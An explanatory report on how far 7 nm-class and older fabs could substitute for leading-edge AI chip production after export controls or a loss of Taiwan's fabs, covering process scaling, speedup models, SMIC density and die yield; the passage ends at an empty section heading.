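# Mature-node chip production as a partial substitute after a leading-edge cutoff

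## What a leading-edge cutoff is and which chips would remain

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. The companies that design these chips mostly outsource manufacturing to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories, known as fabs, are mainly in Taiwan. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

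A leading-edge cutoff is the loss of access to new chips from the most modern fabs, either for one country or for the whole world. Fabs working at 7 nanometres (nm) and older would keep running and can also make AI chips, but each chip computes less and uses more electricity for the same work. The question is whether these fabs could keep AI computing power growing.

### Process nodes and where the line falls

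A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named with a number of nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The names once reflected real dimensions. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of fab capacity around the world, they stopped doing so below 16/14 nm because progress came more from new transistor designs and marketing decisions than from making features smaller. For example, the name of TSMC's coming A14 process does not mean that every feature on the chip measures 1.4 nm, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains. One company's "2 nm" also may not match another's.

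Official definitions of an old chip draw the line at different generations, each roughly matching a change in technology. The US regulations on chip subsidies, in the eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* entry, class logic chips as "legacy" if they are from the 28 nm generation or older, which use flat transistors. US export controls begin at 16/14 nm and use the term "advanced-node" for chips from that generation onward. Fabs moved at that point to FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin.

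A third change is in the light fabs use to print circuits. Down to 7 nm, they can use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm, if they expose the finest layers in several passes (multipatterning). According to the OECD, fabs need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light, for 5 nm and smaller. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines.

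That last step matters most for a country or industry that has to fall back on older equipment. "Leading-edge" here therefore means 5 nm-class processes and newer, and "mature" means 7 nm-class processes and older. Samsung's 6 nm process, a refinement of its 7 nm one, counts as mature. The boundary is imprecise because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has been working towards a 5 nm process using only DUV machines, with lower yields and at higher cost. Most published figures for "advanced" capacity start at about 16 nm, so they include many fabs that count as mature here.

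### The parts of an AI chip

A chip, as buyers use the word, is an assembly of several pieces of silicon called dies. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* uses Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, as its example. The logic die, which does the arithmetic, is in the middle, surrounded by six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a pile of memory dies with vertical connections through the silicon. The most common versions of the H100 ship with five stacks enabled. The logic die and the memory stacks sit on an interposer, another piece of silicon whose dense wiring carries data between them.

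To make the logic die, a fab coats a silicon wafer 300 mm across with a light-sensitive chemical, exposes it through a patterned mask, etches away the uncovered material and repeats the cycle through hundreds of steps. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and mounts the good ones. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Joining logic and memory on an interposer is a form of advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its method CoWoS.

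SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The finished stacks go to TSMC, which packages them with the logic die. TSMC also manufactures base dies for HBM, the logic layer at the bottom of each stack, and Micron treats Taiwan as a core location for HBM production. An AI chip that uses Korean memory therefore still depends on Taiwan.

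When leading-edge fabs are unavailable, only the logic die has to move to an older process, but the move is slow. A fab gives its customers a design kit specific to one process, so the H100 would have to be redesigned before a 7 nm fab could make it. Designing a modern AI chip takes a year or longer.

### How much leading-edge logic comes from Taiwan

*Taiwan at the Core* (2026), an industry survey on the website of Taiwan's diplomatic missions, reports that in late 2025 TSMC had over 90% of its capacity in Taiwan, and that the proportion was higher still for its advanced chips. It also reproduces a market forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 in which TSMC has 69% of the three big manufacturers' capacity at 16 nm and below, Samsung 21% and Intel 10%. Together, these figures imply that at least 62% of the three companies' advanced capacity is in Taiwan.

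The best country figures for 2 to 6 nm processes, which are close to the leading edge as defined above, are projections. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute expects Taiwan to hold 61% of world capacity in 2029, the United States 16%, South Korea 11%, Japan 7%, Ireland 4% and China 1%. The institute assumed that every company builds what it has announced, on time. Intel and Samsung have already adjusted their schedules, so Taiwan's share may well be higher. Production has been spreading slowly. In 2022, Taiwan made 69% of logic chips below 10 nm and South Korea made the other 31%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*.

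Taiwan's economy ministry gives a higher figure. It expects 85% of production below 5 nm to be in Taiwan and 15% in the United States in 2030, and about 80% and 20% by 2036, according to the market-research firm TrendForce (2026). Each pair of shares adds up to 100% without counting Samsung's Korean fabs or Intel's Irish one, so the figures make sense only as a split of TSMC's own production, which is how *Taiwan at the Core* presents the 85%.

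Capacity shares understate AI's dependence in particular. Samsung and Intel own a sizeable part of the world's advanced fabs but make very few of its AI accelerators. Samsung's first 2 nm-class product was a phone processor, and Intel's was a PC processor.

### One country shut out

In the first kind of cutoff, governments deny one country leading-edge chips, and usually the machines to make them, while everyone else advances. China is the existing case. The present controls began on 7 October 2022, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The agency's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) widened the equipment controls to impair China's ability to produce advanced-node chips. US and allied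 controls also cover EUV machines, logic dies and HBM.

In this case, TSMC, Samsung and Intel keep producing for the rest of the world, and ASML keeps supplying them. World computing power would barely fall. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself, compared with 72% in the United States.

Every existing fab in the excluded country stays open, including SMIC's 7 nm-class lines, but adding capacity is harder. In 2024, Chinese firms, chiefly Naura and AMEC, had 3.5% of sales among the world's twenty largest makers of chipmaking equipment, compared with 43% for American firms, 26% for Dutch firms and 21% for Japanese firms. Yet China was the largest market for such equipment in the first quarter of 2026, buying $11 billion worth, about 30% of the world total. Export controls have blocked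 sales of the most advanced machines but left much of the trade in older ones open. If suppliers also withheld DUV machines and spare parts, Chinese fabs would have to rely on the small domestic equipment industry, and the cutoff would be more severe. Washington has also tightened and loosened the rules on chips several times.

### Taiwan's fabs lost to everyone

In the second kind of cutoff, war, blockade or a natural disaster stops the fabs in Taiwan, cutting off all their customers at once. This could happen without an invasion. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an early 2026 essay in a technology business newsletter, points out that Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs from a distance. A blockade could idle them without damaging any machines, by holding up incoming materials and outgoing chips.

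The toolmakers would survive. None of the twenty largest has its headquarters in Taiwan, and Japanese firms supply most of the high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits. The world could therefore build replacement fabs with EUV machines, which China cannot do. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build. The people would be harder to replace, because TSMC has nearly 7,000 research staff in Taiwan and starts each new process there.

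Losing Taiwan would also remove some of the mature-node capacity that could serve as a substitute. Taiwan has the second-largest capacity for logic chips at 20 nm and older, after China, according to the OECD. TSMC's existing fab in Japan and the one it plans to open in Germany in late 2027 work at 12 nm and older. A country under export controls keeps all its own mature fabs, whereas losing Taiwan would leave the world with fewer of them. In a war with China, the largest remaining group of these fabs would belong to the adversary.

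Several leading-edge fabs would remain. TSMC's first fab in Arizona has produced 4 nm-class chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. The second is due to start volume production at 3 nm in the second half of 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, wrote that the second fab's equipment was due to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the third fab's in September 2027. TSMC aims to make 2 nm-class chips at the third fab by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date.

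The weak point of TSMC's Arizona fab is packaging and testing. In early 2026 its chips still had to go back to Taiwan for both, as Stratechery noted, and TSMC only began early construction work on its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona that year. After a cutoff, the fab could keep making AI dies, but nobody nearby could turn them into finished devices at scale until such a plant opened or another company took over the work.

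Samsung has leading-edge fabs in South Korea and is adding capacity in Texas. Intel makes 3 nm chips in Ireland and uses its newest process, 18A, in Arizona. Both companies had 2 nm-class products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These products show that the processes work, but they are much weaker evidence of how many large AI dies the processes could yield. Samsung's yields at 2 nm have been unstable. In Japan, the newcomer Rapidus plans to make 2 nm chips, and TSMC has decided to equip its second fab there for 3 nm.

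The second cutoff would therefore be incomplete, with 39% of 2 to 6 nm capacity projected to be outside Taiwan in 2029. But AI chip supply would fall by far more than 61% in the first year or two, because AI chips depend on TSMC's processes and on packaging in Taiwan, and getting a design to work on another company's process takes years. The main exception would be Huawei's Ascend series, which made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025 and has a separate manufacturing chain. Mature fabs would have to cover part of the shortfall while designs were being moved, and supplement the surviving leading-edge lines. For a country in China's position, mature fabs are almost all of the domestic supply.

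### Units for measuring the loss

Some chips do several times the work of others, so computing capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak throughput (the most arithmetic operations per second at a given numerical precision). In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPUs it produces for Google, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each. A weaker chip from a mature fab would count as a fraction of an H100. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can matter a great deal. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

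A cutoff reduces the annual flow, which is the computing power manufacturers add each year. The installed stock is the computing power already in use, and chips already in data centres keep working until they fail or become too expensive to run. But the flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's chips provide about 60% of all the computing power sold to date, so without large additions the stock would soon be much smaller than it would have been without a cutoff.

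The annual flow can fall behind its earlier trend in two ways. A level effect is a lasting drop below that trend, after which growth resumes at the old rate. A growth effect is a lasting fall in the growth rate. Suppose the annual flow is 100 units and would have doubled every year. With a level effect, the cutoff could reduce the flow to a quarter of the trend, after which it would double annually as before. With a growth effect, the flow would not drop suddenly but could grow by only 50% a year.

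| Year | Earlier trend | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 225 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 800 | 759 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 6,400 | 2,563 |

For the first four years, the sudden drop reduces the flow more than slower growth does. From the fifth year, slower growth reduces it more, and by the eighth it leaves the flow at a tenth of the trend, compared with a quarter after the sudden drop. The sudden drop is a level effect, which amounts to a fixed delay, here of two years. At the growth rate of recent years, with a doubling about every nine months, the same fourfold drop would mean a delay of eighteen months.

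## Speed, density and power lost on older processes

How much computing power would fall after a cutoff depends partly on how much worse chips made on older processes are. A transistor is an electrical switch, and making it smaller lets more arithmetic units fit on the same area of silicon. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so the chip can run at a higher clock speed. Each operation takes less energy because they move less electric charge and can work at a lower voltage.

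Until the mid-2000s, speed, density and power use improved together. Engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a die with more of them drew no more power than its predecessor. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. Voltage no longer falls in step with transistor size. Density still improves with each node, but speed and energy use improve much less.

*Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, puts numbers on this. Its main question is whether a well-designed chip on a 12 nm process can match AI chips from newer ones. It starts from these estimates, in which 12 nm is always 1:

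| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power per transistor | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Switching delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

From 7 nm to 3 nm, transistors become 2.9 times as dense and switch 1.6 times as fast, but the power each one uses falls by only 30%. A 3 nm die would therefore draw about twice the power of a 7 nm die of the same size, even at the same clock speed.

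The 5 nm and 3 nm columns are projections based on a 2017 set of scaling equations, which stopped at 7 nm, and a 2019 news article. Both sources predate the first 5 nm products. The lack of any power saving between 5 nm and 3 nm is particularly doubtful.

### SMIC's density compared with TSMC's

The density gap is smaller between processes now in production. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P, the 3 nm-class process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits 224 million. The ratio is just under two, compared with 2.9 in the table.

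The figure for N+3 agrees with a physical measurement. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on N+3, and a budget phone chip made on N6, TSMC's refined 7 nm process. They measured the circuits' standard building blocks under an electron microscope and calculated 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. An earlier teardown, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), found N+3 significantly less scaled down than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. N+3 is therefore a very good 7 nm-class process, and this report counts it as mature.

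SMIC reached this density without EUV machines by pushing multipatterning further than TSMC had to. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, which takes quadruple patterning, while the corresponding wires in N6 are about 40 nm apart and need only double patterning. Intel's much newer 18A process has shipped with a wider spacing of 36 nm but is denser than N+3 overall, because density depends on the whole stack of wiring and on cell size. The additional patterning steps raise SMIC's costs and create more chances for misalignment, which can lower yield.

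Ahmad and Wagner estimate that another process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would have to shrink the cells again and use quadruple patterning on more layers. Meanwhile, TSMC aims to start production on a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class process by 2029, so Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two until 2030.

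The gap is somewhat narrower for a whole chip than these logic densities suggest. Much of an AI die is SRAM, the fast memory that holds data next to the arithmetic units, and SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, expected it to hardly shrink between the processes for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest SRAM cell on N+3 is already slightly smaller than on TSMC's 7 nm and 6 nm processes. A design with large on-chip memories would lose less than half its capacity by moving from N3P to N+3.

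### From better transistors to shorter running times

Doubling the number of arithmetic units does not halve the time a job takes if the chip spends much of that time waiting for data. *Defying Moore* therefore sorts the operations in an AI workload by what limits them. Compute-heavy operations, such as multiplying large matrices, keep the arithmetic units busy. Bandwidth-heavy operations wait for data to arrive from the memory outside the logic die. Latency-heavy operations are too small or irregular to use either resource fully, so delays inside the chip hold them up. The speedup from moving a design to a newer process is then:

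`speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)`

Each `r` is the share of the original running time spent on one kind of operation (bandwidth-heavy, compute-heavy or latency-heavy), and each `s` is the factor by which the new process speeds up that kind. The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that isn't accelerated limits the overall speedup.

For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, the researchers chose the factors as follows:

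- **Compute:** 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit on the die, and each can run 2.165 times as fast, so `s_c` is 14.5. (Both numbers are slightly lower than the rounded entries in the table imply.)
- **Bandwidth:** `s_bw` is 1, meaning no gain at all. The memory stacks are separate components, and even 16 nm chips can connect to high-bandwidth memory.
- **Latency:** `s_l` is the gain in area raised to a power between 0.25 and 1. The square root gives 2.6. General-purpose processors follow a similar pattern, with speed on such tasks growing as the square or cube root of chip area.

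For large language models, the article assumes that 64% of the running time is compute-heavy and 10% is latency-heavy, which leaves 26% for memory bandwidth. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on the 12 nm chip. On the 3 nm chip, the 64 seconds of computing shrink to 4.4 and the 10 seconds of latency to 3.9, while the 26 seconds of waiting for memory do not change. The total is about 34 seconds, a speedup of 2.9 times.

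Waiting now takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, so even infinitely fast logic could not raise the speedup above 3.8. For the article's wider set of benchmarks, which spend half their time in compute-heavy operations, the speedup is 2.1, whereas three successive doublings of density would suggest a speedup of eight.

H100-equivalents count peak arithmetic, so a tally in those units would show the full 14.5-fold difference between these two chips. Such a tally can make a mature-node chip look much worse than it is in use, especially on work that depends on memory.

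### The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm

China has 7 nm-class production, so the relevant comparison for it is between 7 nm and newer nodes. *Defying Moore* puts the speed gain from 7 nm to 3 nm at only 1.45 times for language models. If that were right, losing access to leading-edge nodes would reduce a chip's useful speed by less than a third.

The figure is too low. The researchers calculated the gains from 12 nm to 3 nm (2.9) and from 12 nm to 7 nm (2.0) and divided one by the other, without modeling a 7 nm chip directly. In the example above, the job would take 51 seconds on the 7 nm chip, half of them spent waiting for memory that had not improved since the 12 nm generation.

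Real 7 nm chips came with better memory. When the researchers checked their formula against Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip, and its 7 nm successor, the A100, they used a measured 1.7-fold increase in memory bandwidth. In their profile, the A100 spent 17% of its time on bandwidth-heavy operations when training BERT, a language model from 2018. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, over a longer period, memory bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, more slowly than arithmetic speed at 16-bit precision, which doubled every 1.43 years.

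Holding bandwidth constant is still a fair way to isolate the effect of the logic process, since a designer can attach the same memory to an old die or a new one. The trouble lies in the running-time shares. If both chips get faster memory, both wait less, and the difference between their logic dies matters more. Applying the 64%, 26% and 10% shares directly to a 7 nm chip, with the density and delay figures from the table, gives a gain of 2.2. Other choices move the result considerably:

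| Assumption for the step from 7 nm to 3 nm | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Ratio of two results that start from 12 nm, as in the article | 1.45 |
| The article's shares, applied directly to a 7 nm chip | 2.2 |
| The same, without the gain in clock speed | 1.8 |
| The same, without the clock gain and with today's twofold density gap | 1.5 |
| The article's shares and clock gain, with memory bandwidth doubled on both chips | 2.7 |
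| The shares measured for BERT training on the A100, with the clock gain | 2.6 |

The rows without a clock gain are included because the article treats clock speed inconsistently. It calls its method "iso-frequency" scaling, meaning constant clock speed, but its compute factor of 14.5 includes a 2.165-fold rise in clock speed. Without that rise, the speedup from 12 nm to 3 nm falls from 2.9 to 2.5. A designer could probably use some of the extra speed but not all of it, because the denser die already draws more power at the old clock speed.

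The 64% share is uncertain. The researchers calculated it for a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, but their formula requires shares of the running time on the older chip. If 64% is the share on the 3 nm chip, the same job would take 3.4 times as long at 7 nm. This problem affects the 12 nm result less, because the shares they measured for BERT on the V100 give a factor of 3.2, close to the published 2.9.

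The most reasonable single estimate is that a given design loses about half its useful speed when it moves from a 3 nm die to a 7 nm die of the same size. The loss would be smaller for a country that also lacked good memory, because its chips would spend more of their time waiting for data on either process.

The formula was fairly accurate when the researchers tested it. They predicted how much faster the A100 would be than the V100 on six standard benchmarks, then timed both chips. For BERT, the predicted speedup was 2.3 times and the measured speedup was 2.1. For an image-segmentation model, both were 2.1. The largest error was for a recommendation model, with 1.8 predicted and 1.2 measured. The formula also overestimated the gain on small, latency-heavy operations, where the fourth root of area fitted better than the square root. Because the test used measured gains in computing and bandwidth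 as inputs, it supports the way the formula combines them but provides no evidence for the scaling table or the assumption of constant bandwidth.

### What a specialised 12 nm design could recover

A better design can make up for some of what is lost on an older process. Nvidia's GPUs are programmable and also serve graphics and scientific computing, so they use area and energy for features that AI work does not need. *Defying Moore* describes an alternative named Galileo, a grid of simple processing tiles. It omits 64-bit arithmetic and large register files, the temporary storage that a GPU constantly reads and writes. A small programmable core in each tile sends data to the tiles that will need it without waiting for a request, and a dedicated circuit rearranges matrices on the way to the arithmetic units.

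The researchers simulated two versions on a 12 nm process. They sized the G7 to match the A100 and the G5 to come as close as possible to the H100, which TSMC makes on a 5 nm-class process.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
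| Rated power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |

The G7 has almost the same peak speed as the A100 but ran the benchmarks 2.5 times as fast in inference (using a trained model) and 2.2 times as fast in training. It was faster because it kept its arithmetic units busy for more of the time. The researchers also estimated that it was 7 times as energy-efficient in inference and 6 times as energy-efficient in training.

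The G5 had less room for improvement. Matching the H100's peak speed would have required a chip larger than a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the G5 was designed for 78% of that speed. It was still 1.4 times as fast as the H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training, and its estimated efficiency was 3.8 and 3.0 times as high. These efficiency figures depend heavily on modelled energy per operation. If efficiency were calculated from rated power, which is 350 W for both chips, the G5's efficiency advantage would be no larger than its speed advantage.

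The G5 did worse than the H100 on BERT training, the benchmark closest to a modern language model. Nvidia's result relied on FP8, an 8-bit number format that needs less circuitry and data movement than a 16-bit one. The researchers left FP8 out of Galileo. They argue that it would help their design just as much because it does not depend on the manufacturing process, which is plausible, but they did not simulate it.

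No one has made a Galileo chip. The design needs a clock 70% faster than the A100's on an older process while using less power, and only a manufactured chip could show whether that works. The benchmarks include image recognition and speech models that predate the current generation of language models. The researchers argue that GPT-3 and Llama 2 resemble BERT in structure, but such models need far more memory than BERT, and the G7 has 16 GB. They also tested single machines, whereas AI companies train large models on many thousands of chips at once. The researchers acknowledge that software would be another obstacle, since Nvidia has tuned its own for well over a decade and Galileo's kernels were templates written for the study.

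Even if Galileo performed as simulated, a company with access to 3 nm could build the same design on that process and regain the advantage of the newer node. Specialisation therefore narrows a country's gap with competitors that still have leading-edge chips only while those competitors don't specialise too. If the whole world lost Taiwan's fabs, no competitor would have leading-edge chips at scale, and every design improvement would add to what mature nodes could supply.

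### How much of Nvidia's progress came from the process

Nvidia's chief scientist reported in the presentation *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) that a single Nvidia GPU became about 5,000 times as fast at AI inference in twelve years. Dally attributed a factor of 3 to the move from a 28 nm to a 4 nm process, and the rest to smaller number formats (32), more complex instructions (12.5), sparsity (2) and larger total die area (2). These factors multiply to 4,800.

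Smaller number formats help so much because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length, as in long multiplication by hand. In the lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally explained that going from 32 bits to 16 cuts the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, and Nvidia has since gone to 8 bits and then 4.

Complex instructions save energy in a different way, by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. On a 45 nm process, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs used about 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single multiply-and-add. Newer GPUs multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, and the overhead has fallen to about 11%. Nvidia sells the units that do this as tensor cores.

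The ranking has been stable. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* summarises an earlier version of Dally's account, which ended with the H100 generation. In that version, process improvements contributed a factor of 2.5 to a thousandfold gain over ten years.

However, the factor of 3 understates the contribution of smaller transistors. Dally explained in the lecture that it measures only the improvement in performance per watt. He also said that wire spacing shrank by a factor of slightly less than three between 28 nm and 4 nm. Shrinking that much in both directions would fit about eight times as many circuits into the same area. Nvidia used much of the additional room for tensor cores, so part of the gain from complex instructions also depended on density.

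The total of 5,000 is also on the high side. It includes a doubling for sparsity, a method of skipping multiplications by zero that, according to Patel and colleagues, no one uses in practice. It also compares 4-bit arithmetic in 2024 with 32-bit arithmetic in 2012. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise mixing number formats in this way and conclude that it nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. They doubt that formats can keep getting shorter.

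The process looks more important when the number format is held constant. In *Defying Moore*'s specifications, the H100 has 2.4 times the A100's peak speed at 16 bits and 1.4 times its rated power, so it does 1.7 times as much per watt. In the article's scaling table, the move from 7 nm to 5 nm accounts for a factor of 1.4. The process therefore supplied most of that generation's efficiency gain, with a factor of about 1.2 left for everything else.

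Other generations relied more on design. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia's B300, an upgrade of the Blackwell chip on the same process, gained about 50% in 4-bit speed because the company replaced many of its 64-bit arithmetic units with 4-bit and 6-bit ones. Rubin followed in 2026 with 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times Blackwell's 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026*. Its 4-bit speed rose fivefold, from 10 to 50 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second), according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Before the launch, Patel and colleagues had expected the gain to come from several changes. Nvidia moved the communication circuits onto separate dies, freeing perhaps 20–30% of the main dies for computing, and planned for a higher power limit. Patel and colleagues also expected larger tensor cores.

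Most of these design improvements would survive a cutoff. A company that had to go back to 7 nm could keep its tensor cores and 4-bit formats, and also its multi-die packages if someone could still assemble them. Its chips would be better than the 7 nm chips of 2020, though perhaps not by much. The A100, one of those 2020 chips, has a peak of 1,248 trillion operations per second on 4-bit integers, according to Nvidia slides on the website of the ACM, a society for computing professionals. Huawei's Ascend 950, a 2026 chip on SMIC's N+3, reaches 2,000 trillion in a 4-bit floating-point format, on about the same total area of logic. That is roughly 1.7 times as many operations per square millimetre after six years, partly because the process is denser.

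The Ascend 950 also shows how the penalties combine today. Epoch AI compares its 2 petaflops with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300, which is 6.75 times as much. Huawei uses two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, probably to protect its yield, while Nvidia uses two of around 850 mm², nearly the maximum size. Area accounts for a factor of about 2.1. The B300's 5 nm-class process is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3. The remaining factor of about 2.6 must come from clock speed, power and the design of the tensor cores. Some of that is due to the process, since better transistors allow a higher clock at the same power, but density accounts for only a small part of the gap. Density's share will grow as Nvidia moves production to Rubin.

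### Energy efficiency measured on SMIC's chips

Few measurements exist of how much energy SMIC's transistors use, and the most detailed public evidence is the teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030. In its starkest comparison, one of Apple's low-power processor cores delivers 20% more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, so it does 5.4 times as much work per watt.

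This figure reflects more than the difference in process. Apple's chips are made on newer TSMC nodes, but they also have better core designs, and a core built for low power is usually more efficient than one built for speed. A closer match is the fast core in Apple's 2020 M1, made on TSMC's 5 nm process. It draws about the same power as Huawei's core, 4.5 W, but is 57% faster because it does 35% more work per clock cycle and runs at a clock speed about 16% higher.

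The process's share of the M1's advantage is therefore between 16% and 57%. The higher clock speed comes most directly from better transistors, but the process also contributes to the work done per cycle. Ahmad and Wagner point out that denser nodes let Apple and others fit wider cores and larger caches into the same area. The scaling table's estimate for 7 nm to 5 nm, 1.4 times the work per watt, falls within that range.

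SMIC's own progress has been uneven. The chip's medium-sized cores are 22% smaller than their predecessors on N+2, SMIC's previous process, and do 17% more integer work per clock cycle, but their power use rose faster, so their integer efficiency fell by 7%. The smallest cores became 45% more efficient at integer work. Neither type could hold its rated maximum clock speed, which points to problems with heat, power or stability. SMIC has evidently been better at fitting in more transistors than at reducing the energy each one uses.

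The comparison with TSMC's N6 covers only physical dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner did not run the same circuit on both processes, so the energy penalty of using SMIC's process instead of TSMC's at equal density remains unmeasured. Phone processors are also an imperfect guide to AI chips. A phone core spends much of its effort predicting and reordering instructions, which Apple's cores do very well, while an AI chip consists largely of identical arithmetic units doing predictable work. The fivefold difference with Apple would therefore probably be much smaller between two AI chips.

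Huawei has since changed its approach. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the company's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, bonds an N+3 die to an N+2 die. Stacking shortens the wires between the processor cores and their memory, which should allow a lower voltage at the same clock speed.

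## Die size, yield and manufacturing cost

A less dense process also makes chips more expensive, because the same circuit takes up more silicon. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, which would cover about 1,500 mm² at the density of TSMC's N3P process and 3,000 mm² at the density of SMIC's N+3. Even if wafers cost the same on both processes, the silicon for each chip would cost twice as much on N+3.

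No fab could print either version as a single die. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, or reticle, onto one patch of the wafer at a time. A die normally has to fit inside one patch, which limits it to about 850 mm² (the reticle limit). Rubin's circuit would therefore need two dies on N3P and at least four on N+3. Using an older process does not lower the limit. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML Dilemma*, DUV machines expose the same area as standard EUV machines, while the newest EUV machines, known as high-NA, expose half as much.

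Designers get around the limit on die size by dividing the circuit among several dies and connecting them in one package. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistor density to rise by only about 20% in that time. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both.

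### How yield falls as dies grow

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

`yield = exp(-defect density × area)`

Defect density times die area is the average number of defects per die, and the exponential of minus that number is the probability that a die has none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a yield of 35% falls to 12%.

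Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work. The Kirin 9020 is a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+2 process. A 70% yield implies an average of 0.36 defects per die, or 0.26 per square centimetre. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have 2.1 defects on average and a yield of 12%, while a 400 mm² die would have 1.04 defects and a yield of 35%.

The table extends the example to a whole 300 mm wafer. The die counts use a standard approximation for the space lost around the wafer's edge.

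| Die area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies | Working silicon (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 70% | 459 | 321 | 44,000 |
| 400 | 35% | 143 | 51 | 20,200 |
| 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 | 9,500 |
| 800 | 12% | 65 | 8 | 6,500 |

Splitting an 800 mm² die into two 400 mm² dies saves silicon if the dies are tested before packaging. A defect then wastes 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800, and the packaging plant can combine any two dies that passed. Splitting does not reduce the number of defects, so the chance that two dies chosen without testing both work is 12%, the same as for one 800 mm² die.

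The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because defects tend to cluster and so leave more dies with none. A common variant that allows for moderate clustering gives about 19% for the 800 mm² die. The maker of an AI chip can also switch off a faulty arithmetic unit and sell the chip as a slower model. A company that counts these chips as good will report a higher yield from the same wafer.

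### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

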